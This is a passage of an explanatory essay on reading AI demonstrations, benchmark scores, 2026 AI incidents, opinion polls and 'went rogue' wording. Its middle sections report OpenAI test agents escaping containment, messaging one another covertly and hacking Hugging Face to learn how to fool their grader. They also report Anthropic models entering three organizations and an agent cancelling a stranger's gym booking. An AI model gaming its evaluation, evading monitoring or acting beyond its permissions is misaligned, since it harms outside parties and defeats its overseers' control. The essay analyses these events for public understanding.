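The choice of task may have helped as well. Computer science students often write small operating systems, and there are plenty of public examples, as Google itself says. Rabanser and colleagues found no sign that Google had checked whether the agents copied existing code. They add that even without direct copying, patterns the model had memorized in training could have made the job relatively easy. A particular company's payroll program may be harder for an AI system to build, even though an operating system sounds more difficult, because the payroll may depend on rules that nobody has written down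 and that the system can't have learned from public code.

Google could have settled the question of copying by publishing the code. It released only a short video and its own account of the run, without the code, prompt or logs. Rabanser and colleagues do credit Google for stating the exact cost, which many companies leave out.

They conclude that the project adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods "without getting stuck or confused". A reader commented under the article that this hardly follows from a list of things Google failed to disclose. The reader is right about getting stuck, since Google built a mechanism to restart agents that get stuck. Google's account, if accurate, supports the narrower conclusion that a team of agents with a great deal of supporting software can finish a project of thousands of steps at least once.

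### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders know far more about how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got its two scores on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, and a system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

ARC Prize built the ARC-AGI-3 test and also ran it on GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on the day of the launch, gives a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

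The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. As a game goes on, the model carries forward only the notes it has chosen to write down. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record of a game gets long, it condenses the record so that the model can still use its earlier work. (This is called *compaction*.)

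OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol had to work the game out again at each move, with a shrinking record of what it had already tried. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

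OpenAI obviously prefers the higher number, but its argument is reasonable. It uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex, so a test without them measures a setup that few customers use. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it allows a fair comparison between companies. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing Astra with a rival model, while the 99.9% is more useful to a programmer who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's tools.

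ARC Prize also published the scores and costs for all six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
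| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Both headline figures are the best of six scores, but this matters far more for the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was more than three times its worst. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting, so OpenAI did not reach 99.9% by spending more on computing.

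In its launch post, OpenAI used the higher figure, 99.9%, and announced that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that number then spread widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch report made the same comparison.

With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, or about 55 points. With OpenAI's settings, it rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, or about 62 points, though this comparison is rough because only Sol's score is for the public games. Comparing Sol's Standard score with Astra's score under OpenAI's settings gives a gain of 92 points, which exaggerates a very large improvement by about half or more. Reporters could have avoided this mistake on the day, as Buntz (2026) did by putting both harnesses in the headline, *GPT-6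 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

Companies can also choose which test scores to publish, just as they choose which clips to show. TNW reports that the magazine Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication, some more than once. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and the test set-up are still changing. He suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a figure, which would be useful under either explanation.

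The choice of test mattered at least as much as the choice of harness. Astra scored 61 at its launch on the Intelligence Index, a broad measure run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, according to TNW. Someone who saw only that score would think OpenAI had made no progress, while the ARC-AGI-3 result alone would suggest a huge leap. Astra had become far better at some things and worse at others, including several kinds of office and scientific work. ARC Prize warned that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It also said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a person.

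### How viewers generalize

Even a viewer who knows how a company produced a demonstration has to guess what else the system can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this guess. They use the term *human generalization function* for the rule by which people turn what they have seen a model get right or wrong into beliefs about where else it will succeed.

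Researchers collected about 19,000 examples of people generalizing in this way, across 79 tasks from two large sets of test questions, MMLU and BIG-Bench. Software for analysing language could predict people's guesses, which means that people generalize consistently rather than at random.

Vafa and colleagues compared these expectations with how the models performed. More capable models, such as GPT-4, sometimes did worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

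It may seem odd that a better model can give worse results. An invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose that a right answer gains the user 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10. If the model is right with probability *p*, using it pays only when

$$p - 10(1-p) > 0$$

or when *p* is above about 91%. A sensible user will therefore trust the model only with questions it seems almost certain to get right.

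| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on questions that look easy | 95% | 90% |
| Right on questions that look hard | 25% | 90% |
| Questions people give it | Easy ones only | All of them |
| Average result per question used | Gain of 0.45 | Loss of 0.10 |

People soon see the weaker model fail at hard questions, so they use it only for easy ones, where it does well. When they see the stronger model succeed at hard questions, they assume it will get the easy ones right too and stop being careful. The stronger model is right more often overall (90% against 60%, if half the questions look hard), but its users lose points because they don't expect its mistakes on easy questions.

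The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux describe a similar mistake. They argue that people judge an AI system as they would a person, so they expect it to struggle with whatever people find hard. This is usually sensible with people. A student who can do calculus can almost certainly do long division, and one who fails at long division probably can't do calculus. But an AI system may be able to do calculus and still fail at long division.

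A model that can do research mathematics can still be worse than an ordinary member of the public at a simple-looking game. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem that mathematicians had worked on for a long time. Yet Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, where OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. This was partly because the harness kept erasing Sol's reasoning, but even with its reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3%.

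A demonstration of an AI system failing at something easy can mislead people as badly as one of it succeeding at something hard. People would overestimate Sol at the games if they saw only the mathematics, and they would probably never have guessed that it could do the mathematics if they saw only the games.

It is probably harder to generalize from a launch video than from the answers in the study by Vafa and colleagues, where people could learn from wrong answers as well as right ones. A company has little reason to show its system failing. But the study is from 2024, and people who have used AI every day since then may have learned where it makes mistakes. They would have to keep relearning this, because each new model makes different mistakes.

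### What one success can prove

Demonstrations are much better at showing what is possible than what is typical. An *existence proof* is evidence that something can happen at least once, but it doesn't show how often it happens. One genuine success is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do something, even if the system failed 59 times first.

Astra's results contradicted a prediction of this kind. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that an AI system might solve a game but would need far more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says its expectation still holds for systems that search by brute force, but not for the best models.

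Astra's result is a stronger existence proof than Google's operating system. ARC Prize had no product to sell and had predicted the opposite result, and Astra completed many levels rather than one project. Google's claim depends on the company's own account of a single run. If the agents copied most of the code, the run would prove much less than it seems to.

A system's rare successes can also be an early sign that later systems will succeed often. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Dismissing GPT-5.5's few successes as flukes would have led someone to underestimate its successors. Reinforcement learning is one possible reason for such gains, because developers can reward a model for completing a task that it manages 5% of the time, but not one that it never manages.

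An impressive demonstration may not become routine within a year. People mostly remember the ones that did, which is another selection effect. A fair test would list all the striking demonstrations from one year and count how many of those tasks ordinary users could rely on AI to do a year later. Showing that a system can do a task once also doesn't show when it will do it reliably. Raising the success rate from 5% to 50% may take one new model, while raising it from 95% to 99.9% may take many.

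### Questions to ask about a demonstration

Most people can't repeat a demonstration, but they can look for the answers to a few questions:

- How many attempts did the company make, and did it decide in advance which one would count?
- What did people do before and during the run? This includes writing instructions, restarting stuck agents and fixing mistakes.
- Which harness did the system use, and can customers get it?
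- Why did the company choose this task? Are there many published examples that the model could have learned from?
- What did the failed attempts cost, as well as the successful one?
- Has anybody outside the company seen the code and logs, or repeated the result?
- How did the previous model do on the same task, with the same harness and the same number of attempts?

Only the answer to the last question helps people judge the pace of progress. Google partly answered it by saying that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro could not build the operating system. That would be good evidence of improvement if Google had also said how many times each model tried.

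The most important of the other questions depends on what somebody wants to know. A scientist who doubts that AI can do a task at all should ask for the code and logs, which could reveal copying or human help. A business deciding whether to rely on the system should ask how many attempts the demonstration took.

Showing that a system is reliable takes many attempts. If a system succeeds 20 times out of 20, one can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is above about 86%. Being equally confident that the rate is above 95% requires 59 successes in a row. At $916.92 each, 59 operating systems would cost about $54,000, which Google could easily afford but many independent researchers could not.

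## What an incident shows, and how the public read those of 2026

AI incidents, such as a system breaking into another company's computers, usually happen against the developer's wishes. In one respect this makes an incident better evidence than a launch video, because nobody picked it out of 60 attempts to make a product look good. But the public hears of only some incidents, and which ones depends on who was looking and who decided to disclose what they found.

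### Counting incidents

Suppose that people ran AI agents a million times last year and six million times this year, and that 10 incidents involving agents became public last year and 30 this year. The number of public incidents per run would have halved, even though the total had tripled. Many readers would conclude from the total that agents had become three times as dangerous.

| | Last year | This year |
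|---|---|---|
| Known incidents | 10 | 30 |
| Agent runs | 1 million | 6 million |
| Known incidents per million runs | 10 | 5 |

The number of known incidents tripled only because people ran agents six times as often. Any one run was half as likely as before to end in a known incident. A government planning for damage should look at the total, since thirty break-ins hurt more people than ten, but the rate is what shows whether agents are becoming better behaved.

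Numbers this small are also noisy. If the incidents happened independently, the 95% interval for the change in the rate runs from a fall of about three-quarters to a rise of about 2%. That range barely includes no change, but it means even the halving could be due to chance.

The number of incidents that the public knows about is

$$N = R \times p \times d \times s$$

where *R* is the number of runs, *p* is the chance that a run causes an incident, *d* is the share of incidents that somebody detects, and *s* is the share of detected incidents that somebody discloses. Only *p* measures how often a run goes wrong. In the example, suppose that companies disclosed everything they detected, but detected 20% of incidents last year and 40% this year. Then the true number rose from 50 to 75, and the true rate fell by three-quarters. If detection had instead dropped from 40% to 10%, perhaps because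 agents had become better at hiding what they did, the true rate would have doubled. The same 10 and 30 known incidents fit both stories.

Even *p* depends on the conditions a model runs under as well as on the model itself. An agent should cause less trouble with its usual safeguards and a task it can finish than with the safeguards off and an impossible task. A company that runs more stress tests will probably have more incidents, even if its models haven't changed.

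It is also unclear what counts as one incident. In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* described an agent whose owner asked it to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's place, and it cancelled a stranger's. Axios told this story alongside an attack in which hundreds of agents hacked into a company, and a simple count would give the two events equal weight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were or how many runs they came from.

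### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets online, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its internal network. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. The agents had reached some internal data and several credentials used by its services, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. It didn't know whose model had carried out the attack.

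Five days later, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable one that wasn't. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and turned off the filters that normally block such work, to measure the most they could do. The models had no direct access to the internet, but they found a way to reach it. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke in to get them.

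This account made the attack a story about cheating in an exam, which is easy to understand and repeat. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported the story in Fortune under the title *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*. The Los Angeles Times likewise explained that the AI had broken the rules because this was the quickest way to get the answers.

METR changed the account of the incident on 26 August. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

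The agents on the message board mostly didn't need the answers. Within hours of setting it up, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed the scoring program would check how they had got the answer and fail them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it.

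The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's own version of the test never checked the method. Many agents had the correct answer for days while they continued to attack Hugging Face, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The old account is still partly true. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) lists finding solutions to particular tasks among the other reasons agents gave for joining, and OpenAI still counts looking up solutions online as a main cause. The agents were cheating in both versions, but the two versions suggest different remedies. If the agents wanted the answers, OpenAI could have hidden them better, but that would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and misunderstood the marking.

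OpenAI's figures suggest that it should have started with the tasks. Before the attack, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task from this group was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Removing the impossible tasks might have prevented most of the trouble without any change to the models, though the same models could still have behaved badly on impossible tasks elsewhere.

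The August account is better evidence than the July one, but it also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, most of them far too long to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators caught it making mistakes and say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cuts they point out.

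Some journalists combined the two accounts. A week after METR published its findings, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) gave the new figures for agents and messages but repeated the old explanation that the agents attacked because they had concluded Hugging Face would have the solution. A reader of that article would know how large the attack was but misunderstand its purpose.

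### Why the disclosures came together

OpenAI's announcement led other companies to look for similar incidents. Anthropic began reviewing records of its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post. By the next day it had found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organizations. It notified the organizations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The earliest case dated from April, according to PBS' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

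At the Black Hat security conference in early August, OpenAI also revealed that its agents had been leaving each other messages for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The first known message was from 12 May.

| Event | When it happened | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organizations' systems | April to July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents begin leaving each other messages | From 12 May | Early August |
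| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's part on 21 July |

The incidents were spread over about four months, but they reached the news within a few weeks of summer. Many were reported together because companies were checking their records at the same time. Somebody who followed only the news would have seen no incidents in the spring, and AI would have seemed to become dangerous suddenly in July.

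Official lists can have the same problem. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, although the breaches it covers began in April. A chart of incidents by month that used the entry dates would put the Anthropic breaches in September. It would also count them as one incident, though they affected three organizations.

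The incidents may not have been independent either. Anthropic notified the organizations its models had entered and Irregular, its partner in the tests. OpenAI later reported that a misconfigured test at Irregular had let models reach the public internet. If similar mistakes in one contractor's set-up contributed to incidents at both AI companies, those incidents are weaker evidence of a general change in AI than they appear to be.

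The incidents also differed more than the headlines implied. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, suggests an escape. But bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" that had mistakenly given its models internet access. The models were doing an exercise in which they had to find a secret hidden on another computer, and they got into the real organizations by basic means, such as guessing weak passwords. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* also attributes an incident at Meta to a misconfigured test. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier, whereas Anthropic's models already had internet access, so only the OpenAI incident shows that an AI system can get out of an environment that its makers tried to close.

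What people heard depended heavily on what was detected. According to Chan's headline, two of the three organizations hadn't noticed the intrusion, so those cases might never have become public if Anthropic hadn't searched its own records. OpenAI also missed a warning. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

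Disclosure is voluntary in many of these cases, and companies may disclose less if doing so harms them too much. Wijk and colleagues admit that while drafting their findings they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, though they stand by their conclusions. If companies did become more secretive, the number of known incidents could fall while the true number rose.

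### What the attack did and didn't establish

The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents could get out of a closed test, find previously unknown flaws, and break into a real company without a person directing them. Nobody had staged it, and Hugging Face had announced the break-in before learning who was responsible. A demonstration would probably have been less convincing, because critics would have asked whether the company behind it had made the target easy.

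The attack on Hugging Face shouldn't have much changed specialists' view of what the models could do. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argues that tests and expert assessments had already pointed to this level of skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular had found that Sol could discover unknown flaws in widely used software. The attack added evidence that these skills carried over from tests to a real company with people defending it.

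One of METR's investigators took the attack much more seriously. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called it "absolutely wild" and "a major warning shot". Her view is compatible with Epoch AI's, which was mostly about whether the models were able to carry out the attack, whereas she had spent days studying why hundreds of agents did so. Some of the agents had noted that the attack was probably outside their instructions before joining in. A company can learn little from a test of hacking skill about what a model will do when nobody has asked it to hack a particular target.

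The attack was also strong evidence that OpenAI's containment had failed. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate had communicated for days and had regained internet access after OpenAI closed an earlier route. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, said in PBS' *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that people should pay as much attention to OpenAI's weak monitoring as to the power of its models. He has a point, because with better supervision the same models might have led only to a report of a blocked attempt, which would have shown much the same ability but attracted far less attention.

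A single incident gives only a rough idea of how often such attacks happen. If serious attacks of this kind occur independently and at a steady rate, seeing one in a year is consistent with an average of anywhere from one every 40 years to five or six a year. The real uncertainty is greater, since the rate is unlikely to be steady while the models and the number of agents keep changing.

The share of agents that joined the attack is a poor guide to how often agents would attack elsewhere. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were no more than 3.5% of the agents, but they influenced each other. One agent set up the main message board, others found it, and the messages they read there changed what they did. On another day the share might have been nearly zero, or several times higher. It also comes from a test with weakened safeguards and many impossible tasks, on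 which agents worked for an unusually long time. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. People who use GPT-5.6 Sol at work can't work out from any of this how likely it is to attack somebody on their behalf. Wijk and colleagues think the filters on the public version would probably have blocked many of the steps.

A single attack also can't show how fast AI is improving. To measure that, someone would have to give an older model the same tasks, number of agents and weakened safeguards, and see how far it got. OpenAI has made part of this harder by deactivating and encrypting the main model involved. That was probably a sensible precaution, but METR's investigators couldn't run the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

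OpenAI did report that unauthorized messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This suggests that training can reinforce the behavior. But all the data came from a single run, so they don't show that each new generation of models behaves worse than the last.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a fuller investigation would examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, and whether the company's remedies would work. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. Its six-day investigation did not address these questions or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. Most people who read that an AI had gone rogue would want to know all of this.

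### The opinion polls of September

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% thought the effect was positive. The negative share was up from 36% in August and was the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March.

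It would be easy to read this as the public's response to a summer of AI incidents. But a rise of three points between two polls of this size is too small to rule out chance. If the August poll was about as large as the September one, the 95% margin of error for the change is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.39\times0.61}{1277}+\frac{0.36\times0.64}{1277}}\approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 points. This is larger than the 3-point margin that Reuters and Ipsos give for a single poll, because both polls contain error. The true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion hadn't changed at all, two such polls would still differ by three points or more about 12% of the time.

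Opinion may still have changed. The best single estimate is a real rise of three points, and a real rise of six would also fit the data. Each poll would have needed about 2,000 people for a three-point gap to reach the margin of error. September's figure was a record, but that adds little evidence because every series has a highest reading. Several further rises in a row would be much better evidence.

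The timing also makes the July attack a doubtful explanation. OpenAI had admitted its part on 21 July, before Reuters and Ipsos took their August poll, so any immediate shock should have affected both figures. A rise between August and September could still come from METR's findings or from people gradually hearing more about the attack, but there are many other possible causes. An Anthropic researcher publicly quit in September because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still works there, put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 69% of respondents said they had followed that news. There were also local arguments about data centres and an election campaign. A poll taken that month can't show how much each of these mattered.

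A Quinnipiac University poll published ten days later, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), allows a comparison over a longer period. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed from its poll of 30 March, before any of the incidents became public. This is some evidence that general opinion did not shift much over the summer. It is weaker evidence about fear of AI agents, because someone could be alarmed by the Hugging Face attack without expecting it to affect their own daily life.

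After two months of headlines about rogue agents, Quinnipiac found that 38% of respondents were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when it asked them to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 33% because the two polls asked different questions. Someone who told CBS they worried about both AI acting on its own and human misuse could still name misuse when Quinnipiac asked which was the greater danger. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Reuters/Ipsos likewise found support for slowing down,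 with 55% calling it a good thing and 13% a bad thing.

None of these findings measures what people believe AI can do. Suppose one person is worried because she thinks AI agents are brilliant hackers, and another because he thinks they are unreliable programs that careless companies have connected to everything. Both would tell Reuters and Ipsos that AI is bad for society, though they disagree about its abilities. A third person might believe AI is improving very fast and be delighted. The question about human survival doesn't separate these views either, because it concerns future systems, which each respondent can imagine differently.

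To measure beliefs about progress, pollsters could ask how long a programming task the best AI systems can usually finish, or whether a system that failed at something last year would succeed today, and compare the answers with METR's measurements. Without such questions, a rise in worry could mean that people had noticed AI systems becoming more capable, lost trust in the companies, or seen a frightening headline. Trust was low, with 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll having little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

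### Does it matter that the agents "went rogue"?

Saying that an agent "went rogue" is *anthropomorphic*, meaning that it describes a machine as if it had human qualities. A rogue is a person who chooses to break the rules. Computer scientist Stuart Russell told Tuquero that agents may "go rogue" when they do things their instructions didn't explicitly include, and compared this to a chess program beating him at chess. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology, said that agents can go rogue for various reasons but that sentience isn't one of them. Readers who know the phrase from films about killer robots may not understand it this way.

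Critics of such wording think it helps the companies. In the Los Angeles Times, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru accuses companies of turning their bad practices into marketing material. Rumman Chowdhury, formerly the US government's science envoy for AI, points out that an agent does nothing until a person gives it an objective. On this view, saying "OpenAI's models went rogue" blames the models for something OpenAI did by testing them carelessly. Marcus sees the problem but thinks it is hard to avoid, because our everyday words for what these agents do make them sound like people.

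People may overlook the companies' part in AI failures. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short descriptions of failures by an imaginary chatbot. Most participants knew about failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but they were often unaware of those that come from earlier decisions about how to build or release it, such as careless data collection. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' attack was visible, but the impossible tasks and weak monitoring were not. However, the study's participants were judging a chatbot, and news reports on the Hugging Face case often mentioned that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards.

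*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the wording itself. Between January and May 2026, the researchers asked Americans for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 815 responses.

Participants read neutral articles about either language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. The researchers wrote two versions of each article. One version of the language-model article said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other replaced that phrase with "the mechanisms behind them". If the wording matters, people who read the first version should have changed their views more than those who read the second, or in a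 different direction.

Hou and colleagues tested whether the wording affected 13 outcomes, including people's views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will replace human workers. They used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data would be if the wording had an effect and if it had none. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

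The results are less clear for language models alone, which are closer to the agents in the news. The evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, including how responsible people held the company that made the system. This counts against the critics' claim that such wording makes people hold companies less responsible, at least immediately. But the results were inconclusive on how responsible people held the AI itself and on whether they thought humans might lose control. These are the beliefs that a phrase like "went rogue" seems most likely to change.

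A fifth group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including a warning that it might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive (Bayes factor over 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). So an hour or less of reading can change what people think about AI, and fixed opinions alone don't explain the lack of an effect in the other groups.

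The same group became more negative about AI, but the evidence favoured no change in their combined answers about AI replacing human work, including whether it would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. Reading a frightening text seems to have made them like AI less without much changing what they expected it to be able to do. The finding is tentative because the group was small, several individual questions gave inconclusive results, and Hou and colleagues compared these people only with their own earlier answers.

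The experiment's results may not apply to headlines. The phrase "how they think" is mild and appeared in the middle of a long explanation, whereas headlines with "went rogue" or "broke out of its cage" make an accusation in large type about a crime that actually happened. Many people read only the headline. Hou and colleagues also point out that small effects could build up over months of exposure, which a single session can't measure, and that their volunteers weren't typical of the American public.

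A closer test would give people the same short account of the July attack under different headlines, such as "OpenAI's models go rogue and hack a rival" and "OpenAI loses control of a hacking test". Researchers would then ask who was to blame, how often such attacks happen and how quickly AI is improving. Hou and colleagues finished collecting their data in May, before the attack. Anyone who ran the test now would have to allow for what people had already read about it.

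## Misleading examples that point in the right direction

Someone who thinks AI has stopped improving may believe a faked video of an AI system and conclude that AI is improving quickly. That conclusion may be true even though the video is fake.

### What counts as directionally accurate

A *directionally accurate example* is false or unrepresentative in itself but moves its audience's estimate towards the truth. To apply the label, one has to know which quantity the audience is estimating, what they believed before, and the true value. If the estimate was *a* before the example and *b* after it, and the truth is *T*, a misleading example is directionally accurate when

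$$(b-a)(T-a)>0$$

In words, an estimate that was too low went up, or one that was too high came down.

The same misleading example can therefore improve one person's estimate and worsen another's. Suppose the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months. Anna thinks it doubles every 24 months, and Ben thinks it doubles every two months. Both watch the same misleading clip, decide that AI is improving twice as fast as they thought, and halve their estimates. Anna's new estimate is 12 months, closer to the truth, while Ben's is one month, further from it.

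People can also move in the right direction and still end up further from the truth. Suppose the true doubling time is four months. Someone who believed it was six months was off by two, and if a clip persuades him that it is one month, he is off by three.

Whether an example misleads also depends on what the viewer infers from it. Suppose a clip shows a robot clearing a table in the best of 50 attempts. A viewer may rightly conclude that robots are improving quickly, but overestimate what this one can do today and underestimate how often it drops a plate. She may also wrongly credit the company in the clip with progress across the whole field.

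Accurate examples can mislead people too, so there are four possible combinations:

| | Right inference | Wrong inference |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate example** | An OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in May 2026, so AI can contribute to mathematical research. | GPT-5's launch in August 2025 had real faults, so AI progress had stalled. |
| **Misleading example** | An OpenAI executive wrongly claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, so AI was getting better at research mathematics. | Fake screenshots from January 2026 showed AI agents conspiring, so agents had begun to plot against people. |

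The conjecture in the first cell concerns the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the model's result the first historically significant proof by AI. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results like this one as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. That inference is right because it is modest. The same example would belong in the next cell if someone concluded from it that AI could now solve most famous problems.

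### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post, though people could watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that can control its owner's computer. The agents discussed programming, their memories and whether they were conscious, and some seemed to be conspiring. Landymore's *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans* describes a manifesto that called humans a "plague" and posts about a private language for agents.

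The Associated Press (2026) reported that Elon Musk saw in the site the "very early stages of the singularity", when AI could surpass human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. ("Takeoff" is a rapid rise in AI's abilities.)

According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the screenshots Karpathy quoted were fake. Landymore adds that a security flaw let anyone take over any agent on the site and make it post whatever they liked. Owners could also tell their agents what to write.

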